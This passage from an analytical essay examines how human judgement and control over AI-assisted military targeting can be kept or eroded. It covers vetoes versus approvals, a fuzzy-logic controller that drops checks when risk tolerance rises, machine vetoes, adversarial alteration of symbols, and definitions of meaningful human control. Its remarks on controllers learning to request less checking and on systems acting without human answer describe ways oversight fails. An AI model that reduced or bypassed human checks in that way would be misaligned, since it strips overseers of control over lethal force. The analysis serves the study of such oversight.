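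Approval also works only if the weapon cannot fire without it. In January 2020, an Iranian air-defence crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, killing all 176 people on board. Bode and Watts relay Iran's account that the operator mistook the airliner for a cruise missile and sought permission from superiors, but could not reach them because of jamming or heavy network traffic. The operator had about ten seconds to interpret the radar data, and fired. Iran's account deserves some caution because its officials at first denied that a missile had hit the plane. If it is right, the rules required approval but the launcher could fire without it, and a missing answer led to a strike just as it would have under a veto.

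### The West Point controller

An officer who must approve every target can become the slowest part of the process. The Army told government auditors that AI had helped it identify 55 targets a day on a recent deployment and that better tools could raise this to 5,000, according to a 404 Media article relayed in Slashdot's *US Army Says It Could Acquire Targets Faster With 'Advanced AI'*. One officer on duty around the clock would have about 26 minutes for each target at 55 a day and 17 seconds at 5,000.

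Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff (2022), in *Expediting the targeting process responsibly using artificial intelligence*, want to save human attention for the targets that most need it. The three wrote at the US Army War College, and the military academy at West Point keeps the paper in its online archive. In their scheme, AI detects a target in sensor images, pairs it with a weapon and estimates the danger to civilians and friendly troops. A controller then selects one of three levels of human involvement for that target:

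- At the maximum level, a person must verify the AI's output at every stage.
- At the moderate level, a person inspects the detection or the risk estimate only if it misses a strict threshold.
- At the minimum level, the AI runs all these stages without a human check.

At every level, an officer makes the final check and authorises the fire mission. If that officer does nothing, nobody fires.

The controller uses the AI's confidence in the detection and the commander's tolerance for risk, both expressed as numbers from 0 to 100. The commander sets the risk tolerance on something like a dial. A conventional program might count 70 as "high" and 69 as "moderate", so a one-point difference would change the whole procedure. Fuzzy logic avoids such jumps by letting a number belong partly to two categories.

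In the example that Lowrance and colleagues give, the AI's confidence is 66, which counts as half moderate and half high, and the risk tolerance is 33, which counts as half low and half moderate. Each pairing of categories has its own rule, such as minimum involvement when confidence and tolerance are both high. A rule's strength is the product of the two memberships, so four rules apply here, each with a strength of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The controller counts minimum involvement as 0, moderate as 0.5 and maximum as 1, and takes the weighted average. The paper stops before the final sum, but a rule table that gives both inputs equal weight would lead to this result:

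| AI confidence | Risk tolerance | Strength | Human involvement | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Moderate | 0.25 | Moderate (0.5) | 0.125 |
| High | Moderate | 0.25 | Minimum (0) | 0 |
| Moderate | Low | 0.25 | Maximum (1) | 0.25 |
| High | Low | 0.25 | Moderate (0.5) | 0.125 |

The total is 0.5. A total below 0.25 would mean minimum involvement and a total above 0.75 would mean maximum involvement, so this target gets the moderate level. Other tables would give the same level if they assign moderate involvement to two moderate inputs and never add checks when confidence or tolerance rises.

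Suppose enemy troops are about to overrun a friendly position and the commander turns the dial from 33 to 66. The tolerance becomes half moderate and half high, the total under the same table falls to 0.125, and the target skips every human check except the last, although the image and the AI's confidence in it have not changed. Lowrance and colleagues intend this, because they regard accepting risk as the commander's job. Setting the dial is a human judgement, but it is about the state of the battle rather than whether this particular object is a rocket launcher.

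Lowrance and colleagues report no tests of the controller and leave experiments to future work. Its most obvious weakness is that it depends on the AI's confidence falling when the AI is wrong. They describe a classifier that learned from pictures of exposed targets in summer and then has to recognise half-hidden ones in winter. They expect it to make mistakes, but its confidence may not drop when it does, and the controller passes on confident mistakes with the fewest checks.

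Lowrance and colleagues call the final human decision a "failsafe" and use it to justify dropping earlier checks. But the last person in a chain usually relies on what earlier people noticed, as the lawyer and the general did in the American drone strikes that Thompson described. At the minimum level, the final officer is the first person to consider the target. Lowrance and colleagues would divide the approvals among several officers and headquarters. If ten officers were on duty around the clock and shared 5,000 targets a day, they would have just under three minutes for each target. That may be enough for a tank in open desert but is probably too little for a van in a town.

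They also suggest replacing the rules with reinforcement learning, which would reward or penalise the controller according to whether people had to correct its past choices. But if tired officers stop correcting mistakes, the controller will receive fewer penalties and could learn to ask for less checking.

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) use if-then rules for a different purpose. The rules would set the level of human control that the law requires for each use of a weapon, based on factors such as where the weapon will operate and how it will perform its task. A commander under pressure could not then lower the requirement by changing a setting, although people would still have to agree on the rules in advance.

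### Approval of limits in advance

A person can also approve limits instead of individual targets, as the users of autonomous weapons do. The draft text of the CCW GGE on LAWS lists limits on area, duration, types of target and number of attacks as ways to keep such a weapon's effects predictable and under control. The later draft would ban using these weapons where their effects cannot be anticipated and limited, which the ICRC (2026) sees as an application of the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks. Neither draft is binding yet. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), American and Russian opposition kept the November conference from ordering work on a treaty.

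The weapon stays on the ground until the officer acts, but after launch it keeps attacking without further action from the officer until it reaches one of the limits.

Limits on place and time can matter more than the accuracy of the software. Suppose a drone mistakes one civilian vehicle in a thousand for a rocket launcher. An officer sends it for two hours to a main road where 2,000 civilian vehicles pass and two real launchers are hiding. On average, the drone will find two false targets along with the two real ones, so half its attacks could hit civilians even though it correctly identifies 99.9% of civilian vehicles. On a desert track with twenty civilian vehicles, the expected number of false targets is 0.02, so the officer's choice between the road and the track is an important decision about civilian lives. A limit of three attacks caps the damage on the road but doesn't make the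 first attack any more likely to hit a real launcher.

Limits on target type are harder to set. Patriot sorts objects by characteristics such as their flight path. Bode and Watts explain that designers define missiles broadly because a system with too narrow a definition would miss one that flies a little slower or comes from an unusual angle. The British Tornado, a friendly aircraft, did not reply to the electronic signal used to identify aircraft. It also met all the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, so the limit on target type did not exclude it.

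People disagree about whether an officer who sets limits has chosen the targets. Sari (2026) points out that most definitions of autonomous weapons depend on the idea of selecting a target, but there is no generally accepted account of what selecting means. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin considers a human still in the loop "at the highest level" if the robot uses force only in support of a mission that a person gave it. This is true in a sense, but it would cover a weapon that searches for targets across a whole province for a month. The narrower the limits, the more the officer knows about what the weapon will hit. An order to attack the only launcher on an empty hillside within five minutes is nearly as specific as approving a picture of the launcher.

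Designers can also combine limits with approval. War on the Rocks describes groups of unmanned aircraft that one operator sends to search an area. When the aircraft find possible targets, they prompt the operator to confirm the classification and then to authorise fire. If the operator does not answer, they do not attack. But such groups depend more on their autonomous functions when the enemy jams the radio. If designers let the area limit count as permission once the link fails, the operator no longer confirms the classification of the actual target or authorises fire on it.

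### Machines that can only withhold fire

Some designs reverse the roles, so that a person or another program orders the attack and the machine can block it. The best known is Arkin's "ethical governor", named after the device that stops a steam engine from running too fast, which his team prototyped for a simulated drone. A person authorises the drone to use lethal force on its mission, and its control software then proposes attacks. The governor blocks any attack that breaks a prohibition, such as the one on attacking hospitals, or that no rule of the mission requires. For the remaining attacks, it searches for a weapon and a release position that keep the expected harm to civilians acceptable for a target of that importance, and blocks the attack if it finds none.

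In one simulation, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural site. In another, it found a convoy near a hospital, a block of flats and a stationary taxi. The governor selected a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings but could have killed the people in the taxi. The programmers had decided in advance that the program would search through weapons and release points but not through time, so it could not evaluate a later strike, after the taxi had left. They had also decided that it would start with the most effective weapon and try a smaller one only if the expected harm exceeded a preset limit.

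The simulations show that the rules produce the intended results when their input is correct. They do not test target identification, the hardest part, because Arkin assumed that a future system would do it accurately. The prototype also does not require anyone to approve a particular attack, so if the supervisor does nothing, the drone fires whenever the governor allows it. Arkin told Hyman, a science writer, that he did not know whether the Pentagon would use the design.

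Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, consider the governor too ambitious, because reasoning about proportionality and rules of engagement leaves a lot of room for error. They propose "minimally just AI", which would only recognise a short list of things that a weapon must not attack, such as a Red Cross symbol, a protected site or a signal of surrender, and would not try to work out what it may attack. People choose the target in the normal way and order the strike. If the weapon then detects something protected that they did not expect, it aborts. If it detects nothing protected and the people do nothing more, the strike goes ahead. Galliott and Scholz have in mind cases such as a guided bomb that hits a bridge just as a passenger train crosses it.

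An enemy might paint red crosses on its ammunition trucks. Galliott and Scholz reply that the weapon would respond only to unexpected symbols, so planners who already knew about the trick could order the attack anyway. They add that armies could check suspicious sites against the Red Cross's records. A subtler attack would alter a real symbol so that software no longer recognised it. Galliott and Scholz discuss an experiment in which researchers altered stop signs so that image-recognition software, given perfectly cropped pictures, took every one for a speed-limit sign. Another team found that a different type of software, which first has to locate the sign in the scene, recognised them all. The second result is somewhat reassuring about stop signs, but Galliott and Scholz report no test of their proposal on a weapon, where smoke, speed and a steep viewing angle would make recognition harder.

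A machine veto can overrule human judgement even though a person still has to order the attack. Armies already restrict that person with no-strike lists, and few people would say the lists take away human judgement. But a wrong refusal can kill. If soldiers are under fire from a building on which the enemy has painted a red cross, a weapon that aborts the attack overrules the only person who understood the situation. An override would give the decision back to the operator, and *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) discusses what operator overrides would involve. However, an override would also let a determined operator attack a real hospital.

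The two designs leave the operator different amounts to judge even when they allow the shot. If minimally just AI allows it, the operator learns only that the system found no protected symbol or signal, and still has to decide whether the target is military and whether the expected harm is excessive. If the ethical governor allows it, the program has already answered both questions, so an operator who trusts it has little reason to think about the taxi. A veto with a short list of fixed prohibitions therefore seems easier to reconcile with human judgement than one that is supposed to weigh everything, even if the second would stop more bad attacks.

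### Changing what the approver sees and does

Designers can also change what a person sees and must do before pressing the button. The Tomahawk experiment that Sharkey cites tested how an interface affects accuracy. In 1988, the crew of an American cruiser with the Aegis air-defence system mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an F-14 fighter and shot it down. According to Bode and Watts, seven years of research followed, and the US Navy redesigned parts of the Aegis interface to remove obvious sources of error. Specialists still doubt whether even the best crew could handle so much data under stress.

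One proposal is to show the operator uncertainty and contrary evidence. This might help because, in Sharkey's account of fast thinking, people readily build a consistent story from whatever is in front of them and ignore what is missing. Farm workers loading muckrakes onto a truck can look like fighters loading rifles, and a man firing a gun to protect his goats from a wolf can look hostile if nobody notices the wolf. A screen could therefore show the next most likely explanation beside the label "hostile" and list what nobody has checked. A confidence figure alone, such as "85%", probably helps less because the operator cannot tell from it where to look. Sharkey's argument rests on general psychology, and he reports no trial of such a screen.

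Lowrance and colleagues propose having analysts sometimes examine images without any cues from the AI. Their main aim is to catch targets that the AI has missed, but this would also give analysts practice at noticing civilians whom the AI has not marked with a box.

An interface could also keep the weapon locked until the operator writes a reason for each approval. This rule would slow down someone who approves out of habit and might reveal that their only reason is "the system flagged it". It would fail once operators learned to paste in a stock sentence, or once the aid began to draft the reason for them. Apparently nobody has published a trial of such a rule on a weapon.

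A second reviewer could help more, but only with a separate view of the evidence. If each of two reviewers wrongly accepts 30% of false targets and their errors are independent, both accept only 9%. If they look at the same screen with the same misleading label, the figure may stay close to 30%. The red team suggested after the Kabul strike would address this by assigning someone to look for innocent explanations. When a strike needs both approvals, it cannot proceed if either reviewer fails to respond, but if the second reviewer can only object, the design is again a veto and the strike proceeds without a response.

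Logs can influence later attacks, though they do not stop the one they record. Galliott and Scholz would have the weapon log every refusal for later review. Hyman reports that Arkin's system would send military lawyers a message to review after the action, which Arkin hoped would discourage illegal attacks. Both are plans, without evidence that they change behaviour. A log of response times could at least show if an officer approved two hundred targets in two seconds each. In training, instructors could include known false targets and see whether the officer rejects them.

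Such measures are hard to add late. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American advocacy group ARI, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service, and proposes that the military certify systems before awarding contracts. In 2003, Patriot commanders who wanted a second look had to improvise one during a war by using the launchers' standby setting.

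## What counts as human judgement and meaningful human control

When armed forces promise to keep a human decision, they may mean that a person causes the shot, approves it, judges whether it should happen, or answers for it afterwards. One person can do all four, as in the example Horowitz and Scharre (2015) give in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* of somebody who kills an enemy soldier with a sword. When a staff, a radio link and a decision aid stand between the person and the target, the four tasks may fall to different people, and some may not be done at all.

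### Causing, approving, judging and answering

Horowitz and Scharre, two American defence researchers, describe a person who sits in a room and presses a button whenever a light bulb goes on. Each press fires a weapon. If nobody has told this person what the button does, they cause every shot without judging or approving any, and it would be unfair to hold them responsible for the deaths.

A person can also approve a strike without causing it or forming a view of it. Suppose an officer clearing a backlog of strike requests accepts one without opening it. Another headquarters has already approved and carried out the same strike, but the message informing the officer went astray. Superiors might reprimand the officer for carelessness but could hardly blame the officer for the deaths.

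An analyst at a third base, watching the same video to learn about enemy supply routes, may study the target for an hour and conclude that an attack would be justified. If nobody asks for this opinion, the analyst has made a careful judgement but has no other part in the strike. A year later, a new defence minister who knew nothing about the strike at the time may have to explain it to parliament.

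Having to explain an act is different from deserving blame for it. In *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, Kozlovski (2025) separates three kinds of responsibility. People are accountable for an act if it would be fair to blame or punish them for it, and answerable if they are in a position to explain and justify it. An act is attributable to them if it expresses their own values. A minister may owe parliament an explanation for a strike even if the strike does not express the minister's values and gives nobody a reason to blame the minister.

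Judgement usually leaves the least evidence of the four, because a record of approvals does not show whether the officer thought about the target.

### Conditions for judgement

To judge an attack, a person needs relevant information about it, enough time to consider that information and some understanding of how the aid can fail. The person also needs the authority to refuse and a real chance that refusing will change what happens. Most of these conditions appear in some form in published definitions. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) reports that such definitions tend to include training, clear information, a means of intervening in time, thorough testing and a system of accountability.

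Authority to refuse a request can give an officer little control if refused requests go to another officer. Suppose each officer approves 80% of requests and they decide independently. After three officers, 99.2% of requests will have been approved (1 − 0.2³), so a refusal usually only delays approval.

The conditions give different results for an officer who approves everything without reading it, a pilot who trusts an intelligence cell, and a commander who sets the limits of an attack hours before it happens.

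| Condition | Officer who approves unread | Pilot who trusts the cell | Commander who set limits earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant information | On the screen, but the officer ignores it | About the scene below, with little on why the cell chose the target | About the area and type of target, but not the particular object |
| Enough time | Depends on the workload | Often seconds or minutes | Hours |
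| Understanding of how the aid can fail | Possible, with training | Unlikely if only the cell uses the aid | Possible, if testers share their results |
| Authority to refuse | Yes | Yes, at least if something looks wrong | Yes |
| Refusal changes the outcome | Yes, unless someone else can approve | Yes, unless another aircraft gets the same target | Yes before launch, and later only with a way to stop the weapon |

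A well-trained officer who handles four requests a day could meet every condition and still not exercise judgement, because the conditions only make judgement possible. Horowitz and Scharre therefore require operators to make "informed, conscious decisions". If the officer instead has only seconds for each target, the time condition is not met, and much of the blame shifts to whoever set the pace.

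The pilot makes a real but smaller judgement. In a planned strike, other people have often approved the target already. Horowitz and Scharre accept this division of work and hold each person responsible for their own part, but add that relying on others does not mean trusting them blindly. A pilot sent to bomb a warehouse cannot tell from the air whether it contains weapons, but can check that it is the right warehouse and notice that a school bus has stopped outside. Judging the warehouse itself is left to the cell, and if the cell accepted an aid's nomination on the assumption that the pilot would catch any mistake, nobody has made that judgement.

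The commander has the most time of the three and perhaps the best understanding of the weapon, but the commander's information goes out of date. Article 36 (2016), a British group that works on weapons policy, argues that in equally complex surroundings, a larger area and a longer operation always mean less control. The surroundings also matter, since a commander may understand a large stretch of sea better than a small area on land. A commander who studies an empty strait at noon may still know at six in the evening what the weapon will meet there, but in a market town the plan could be worthless by then. In both places, the commander has judged a plan without anyone judging the individual target.

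### How the term "meaningful human control" arose

A 2011 UK Ministry of Defence doctrine note described an unmanned aircraft that looks for a certain type of target and reports to a supervisor, who may then authorise an attack. According to the note, letting the aircraft fire based on its own sensors would then be "only a small technical step", and would be legal if the system properly assessed the law's requirements. In March 2013 Lord Astor, a junior defence minister, promised the House of Lords that weapon systems would always be under human control.

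Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) appeared the following month and asked the government to say what it meant by control. People would always set some parameters for an autonomous weapon, so setting parameters could not be enough. Article 36 called for "meaningful human control over individual attacks", which would require at least three things:

- The operator and the planners have adequate information about the target area, the aims of the mission and the weapon's effects, and about why anyone or anything has suggested a specific object as a target.
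- A person takes a positive action to start the attack.
- The people who assess the information and carry out the attack are accountable for the result.

Article 36 was writing about autonomous weapons, but its demand for a reason applies directly to decision aids, because a confidence figure is not a reason.

The phrase spread quickly and became a major theme when states discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva in May 2014, but many people dropped the words "over individual attacks". *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a paper from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, pointed out that speakers might now mean control over weapon systems, over their critical functions, or over individual attacks. An army can have one kind of control without another. For example, if it can switch off an air-defence battery at any time, it has some control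 over the system, even if nobody considers the individual aircraft that the battery shoots at.

The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, the campaign group that Sharkey chaired, proposed a stricter standard that year. Commanders would need full awareness of the target area, time to deliberate, and a way to suspend or abort the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre objected that armies have lacked perfect knowledge of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult, and that even a thrown rock cannot be recalled after release. In their view, a definition that few weapons in history could meet does little to identify what is new about autonomy.

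They started instead from weapons already in use. Soldiers who storm a building may have a fraction of a second to tell a fighter from a civilian. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers. At least 30 countries had defensive systems that could shoot down incoming missiles, rockets or aircraft under human supervision, without a person approving each shot. Horowitz and Scharre thought that people had meaningful control in all these cases, in one sense or another. They concluded that such control has three components:

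1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
2. They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they do is lawful.
3. Designers and testers have made the weapon controllable, and operators have proper training.

Armed forces can accept this standard more easily than the stricter one, and it still excludes the person with the light bulb. But existing practice is not always a good guide to adequate control, and a definition broad enough to include everything armies already do could include their existing failures too. Horowitz and Scharre cite the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 as an example of the worry that a weapon will choose the wrong target and leave nobody responsible, yet Patriot's automatic mode is a supervised defensive system of the kind they treat as acceptable.

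They also left open whether meaningful human control was a new legal requirement or a way of helping people comply with existing law. When their think tank, the Center for a New American Security, addressed the UN talks that April, it took no position on whether states should adopt the term (CNAS 2015).

Article 36 restated its case at the talks a year later. It argued from the premises that a machine applying force with no human control at all is widely considered unacceptable, and that pressing "fire" because a computer indicates it, without clear awareness, is not control in any real sense. It derived from these a need for predictable and transparent technology, accurate information, timely judgement with a chance to intervene, and accountability.

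The phrase has since become less popular at the UN, where the expert group now prefers "context-appropriate human judgement and control", as Hepworth and colleagues note. It is still used elsewhere. GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems* (2026) describes a study that NATO's research organisation released in January, and DiNapoli's *The End of the Loop* (2026) argues that the US Department of Defense should keep meaningful human control of AI.

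### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) give the most developed philosophical account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They begin with John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people are responsible for an act if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. A person with a severe fear of open spaces may see a good reason to help a stranger outside and still be unable to go, so the process does not respond properly to reasons. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but through a process that is not their own.

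Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend these requirements from one person's mind to a whole system of people and machines. They call their version of responding to reasons "tracking" and their version of owning the process "tracing".

A system satisfies the tracking condition if it responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons. To spell this out, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose a commander uses some method to find out whether children are at a target. The method tracks the children only if both of these statements are true:

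- If children were there, the method would indicate that they were.
- If no children were there, the method would not indicate any.

Getting the right answer today is not enough, because the method might be right for the wrong reason. In one well-known case, an algorithm learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It did well, but researchers found that it was detecting the snow behind most of the wolves, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

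If the commander's reasons forbid an attack while children are present, tracking requires both detecting the children and stopping the attack in response. The reasons may belong to designers, lawmakers or commanders, and they need not be good ones. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack may have meaningful human control over that weapon, and that control is part of the reason the commander is guilty.

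The tracing condition concerns who is responsible for an outcome. A drunk driver may be incapable of driving safely at the moment of a crash, but we can trace responsibility back to the decision to drink before driving. Similarly, a system satisfies the condition if at least one person involved in its design or use is in a position to understand what the system can do and what effects it may have, and also to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

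### Applying both conditions to a recommended strike

Suppose an aid recommends a strike on a van outside a farmhouse because the van has visited three addresses linked to the enemy. We can test tracking by changing the facts. If the driver were a vet who had visited those addresses to treat sick cattle, the aid would probably still recommend the strike. If children were playing behind the van, the aid might not detect them, but an officer watching the video could. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven assess people and machines together, so a careful officer can make up for some of what the software misses.

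The commander's reasons may also change. If the commander now wants to question the driver, an officer who knows this will refuse the strike, but an aid still using last week's priorities will keep recommending it. An officer who approves every recommendation without reading it corrects none of these errors. People can also fail the tracking test without software, as the strike cell in Kabul did in 2021 when it wrongly believed that Ahmadi's car contained explosives.

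The tracing condition requires somebody who both understands the aid and expects to answer for the strike. The developer may know that the aid confuses vets and delivery drivers with couriers, but think that the decision belongs to the officer. The officer may expect to answer for the strike, but think that the army has tested the aid thoroughly. Neither meets both requirements, so the system fails the condition even though everybody means well. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between programmers and commanders.

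Making the commander responsible by regulation does not solve this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, on what a general would have to consider before deploying an autonomous weapon. These considerations include its accuracy, whether it can comply with the law in that particular place, what supervision it needs, how quickly staff could deactivate it, whether an enemy could hack it, and how well its operators are trained. A general may not be able to assess all of this during a war. Tracing therefore requires training and institutions that enable someone to understand the system before it causes harm.

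Kozlovski applies the conditions to decision aids, using an example adapted from Baum and colleagues. Herbert, a personnel executive, rejects a job applicant called April because accredited software recommended rejecting her. The software is biased against Black women, but Herbert has good reason to think it is not, and it gives no reasons for its advice. On this account, Herbert is not to blame for the discrimination, cannot explain it, and has not shown himself to be a racist. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. An officer who accepts a nomination from a certified aid could be in much the same position, though the excuse is weaker if video on the next screen contradicted the nomination.

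A common remedy is to have the software give reasons for its output. This would help Herbert, but Kozlovski reports that Santoni de Sio has since argued that explanations are neither necessary nor sufficient to close such gaps. An officer with ten seconds to decide gains little from a page of reasons, and might do better with one warning that the aid often mistakes vets for couriers.

Kozlovski also argues that the idea of tracking reasons runs into difficulty because reasons sometimes do not settle what to do. A person choosing between a career in law and one as a clarinettist may find that neither is better, without thinking them exactly equal. Some strikes may be like this. Destroying a fuel depot tonight might delay an enemy offensive by a day and kill a civilian watchman, and two conscientious commanders could weigh that differently. If an aid scores the strike at 0.62 and waiting at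 0.58, it ranks the strike higher even though the reasons do not settle the matter, and the officer may not realise there was a choice to make.

Neither condition requires anyone to judge the particular target. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubted that the systems of their time could meet both conditions when attacking unsupervised in complex surroundings, but they thought future systems might, if people restricted them to suitable operations. Article 36 would not accept this, because it wants people to make legal decisions and reason morally about each individual attack. A weapon could therefore be under meaningful human control in the philosophers' sense without the human judgement that Article 36 wants.

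### Control and agency across an organisation

Merel Ekelhof, who has examined how the term "meaningful human control" works in military practice, thinks people in the debate look for control too narrowly. Her ICRC article *Autonomous weapons operationalizing meaningful human control* (2018) compares the main rival labels and finds that they mostly describe similar expectations. In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she complained that "nobody knows what the concept actually means in practice". She thinks abstract concepts are of little use if they ignore how armed forces operate, and that meaningful human control is not the only or the best way to describe the human role.

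When commanders, staff, a lawyer and a pilot all contribute to a strike, it is hard to say which of them "has" control. The Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway* imagines an autonomous weapon that mistakenly kills six noncombatants, and argues that it would be wrong to ask only whether its operator had control, because its designers and the planner who allowed its use in that area had control too. In a piece for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, a writer of early briefing papers on the term similarly understands human control as all the structures people create to manage war.

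This wider view reveals more places to prevent a mistake. An engineer can raise the threshold for a "hostile" label months before any officer sees one, and may save more civilians that way than the officer could. But when many people are involved, each can easily assume that someone else has made the difficult judgement. Mark Roorda supports the wider view and, according to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, argued that commanders who follow NATO's targeting procedures keep enough control even when nobody takes part in the attack itself. They replied that a procedure can assign a judgement to a commander who lacks the knowledge to make it.

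Article 36 accepts that information may come from many people and machines, but holds that understanding of the aim, the technology and the surroundings must come together at some point so that an informed judgement is possible. Control can therefore be spread widely, as Ekelhof describes, as long as somebody with the power to refuse understands enough of all three to make that judgement.

In *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, Bode (2025), a professor of international relations, questions whether we can separate the person from the machine at all. Bode uses "distributed agency" to mean that the capacity to decide and act arises from the interaction between people and technology. Armed forces often try to give each task to whichever does it better. Bode objects that this creates new weaknesses, since people are bad at staying alert while they watch a machine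 work. The person or the machine may have more of the agency, depending on the practice, and a person whom planners add only at the end may have no real influence.

*Deciding with AI Systems* (Anna Greipl, Lieber Institute, 2025) gives the example of an aid that looks for threats in the way people walk. It may flag a disabled civilian whose gait was missing from its training data, and an officer with similar assumptions about what a threat looks like will probably not notice the error. After months of using the aid, the officer may also have learned partly from it what counts as suspicious movement, which would make the officer's check less independent than it seems.

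Distributed agency describes this influence better than the idea of a person controlling a tool, but it is less useful for deciding who should have stopped a strike. The software cannot be held responsible, and an investigator who knows only that agency lay in the interaction does not know whether to question the officer, the trainer or the engineer. With Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition, the investigator at least knows what kind of person to look for.

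### Meaningful human command

Hepworth and colleagues, most of them at Australian universities, want to replace control with command. They think control implies constant supervision of machines whose main advantage is acting alone, requires a radio link that the enemy can jam, and slows decisions. Devitt introduced the term "meaningful human command" in 2023 for a scheme in which commanders give directives in advance, much as patients do for their medical care. Hepworth and colleagues base their version on mission command, in which a commander explains the purpose and limits of a mission and lets subordinates work out how to achieve it.

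In their fictional example, which does not involve a strike, a soldier is badly wounded and enemy air defences rule out a helicopter. The commander assigns an unmanned ground vehicle to take the soldier to surgery. It proposes three routes, and the commander chooses a partly hidden one and tells it to put concealment before speed. The vehicle must notify the commander, with a recommendation, if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the best detour would add 7%. The vehicle sends a message, but it does not arrive because the vehicle is in a radio dead zone. The vehicle takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of this partway through and approves it, and the soldier reaches the hospital.

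The commander made a real judgement about the routes and their risks, and the vehicle's action was sensible because waiting could have killed the patient. A vehicle carrying a missile might instead have orders to ask the commander before attacking anything near a house. If it lost the link and attacked because this served the wider purpose, the commander's later approval could not help the family inside. Mission command may suit evacuation, supply or reconnaissance much better than a strike, where the machine should normally not fire if the commander has not responded.

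Hepworth and colleagues answer part of this worry by insisting on certified limits, extensive joint training and human accountability. They also concede that mutual trust, one of the foundations of mission command, does not apply to machines. A lieutenant who exceeds an order can explain why and fears a court martial, while the vehicle can only produce a log. A commander who understood how the vehicle would interpret the order must therefore still account for its choice, which is in effect the tracing condition again.

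The proposal has a good point about timing. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Synthesized Command & Control*, likewise argue that it is far too late by the time an AI asks someone to approve or veto a strike. Much of the real choice lies in the aims and limits that people set earlier, which is a good reason to examine them. The final check is still necessary, because only someone looking at the actual target can see, for example, that a school bus has arrived.

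### Whether the term is too vague to use

Horowitz and Scharre warned early on that without a clear definition, meaningful human control could become an "empty platitude" that only seems to solve the problem. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini observe that states agree only that people must remain responsible for decisions to use lethal force. Two governments could therefore sign the same declaration even if one considers a ten-second veto meaningful and the other requires a careful review of every target.

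Article 36 replies that "meaningful" was always meant to open a negotiation over the details. Those details would still need to be settled if another adjective were used, including "appropriate", which appears in both American and British policy. The Cove, an Australian Army site, sets the two policies' wordings side by side. The law of war also contains open terms. It forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, and Article 36 notes that nobody can say exactly where harm becomes excessive. Amoroso and Tamburrini would settle the details by working out what the main ethical and legal concerns require, and their if-then rules are meant to do this.

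This is a good reply to the charge that the term is useless, because people can agree that the person with the light bulb lacks meaningful control long before they agree about a supervised missile battery. It is a less convincing defence of signing a treaty first and defining the term later, since governments that like the ambiguity would have little reason to remove it.

Much of the vagueness about "meaningful" control is avoidable, at least for decision aids. A military inspector could find out how long officers spent on each target, what reasons the screen showed them, whether they knew the aid's common errors, how often they refused strike requests, and what happened to the requests they refused. If officers had refused forty strikes and thirty-eight went ahead the same night, the inspector could see a problem without first defining "meaningful".

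## Experiments on machine advice and how people check it

In an experiment, researchers decide in advance which of an aid's recommendations will be wrong. They can therefore see whether officers refuse those recommendations rather than sound ones, which a count of refusals alone would not show.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its reliability justifies. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, for example by approving a strike on a tractor that the software labelled a rocket launcher. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, for example by overlooking a child the software did not mark.

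The opposite fault is algorithm aversion, rejecting a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement despite good evidence that the machine is more reliable. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 as an example. According to the paper, the cruiser's Aegis system correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it with their own mistaken identification. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* describes a milder case, in which a pilot in American tests of AI assistants in fighter cockpits switched the assistant off before it could help, convinced that it would be dangerous.

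Aversion can kill civilians too, since an officer who distrusts an aid may ignore a correct warning that people are in the building.

A single wrong approval does not prove automation bias, because the person might have made the same mistake without the aid. Researchers therefore need to know what the person would have decided alone. The simplest way to find out is to ask for a decision before giving the advice.

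### The nine-country study

For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in 2022 in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. A journal published the results in 2024. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings, wing tips and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or to an adversary. They practised on five aircraft without a time limit and learned after each one whether they had been right.

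Ten harder rounds followed. Participants had ten or seven seconds to answer and could see only part of an identifying feature, or none of it. A supposed team member, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, then offered an identification. The researchers described this adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing and training. Participants could keep their answer or change it. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right. In some rounds, participants received no advice and their first answer stood.

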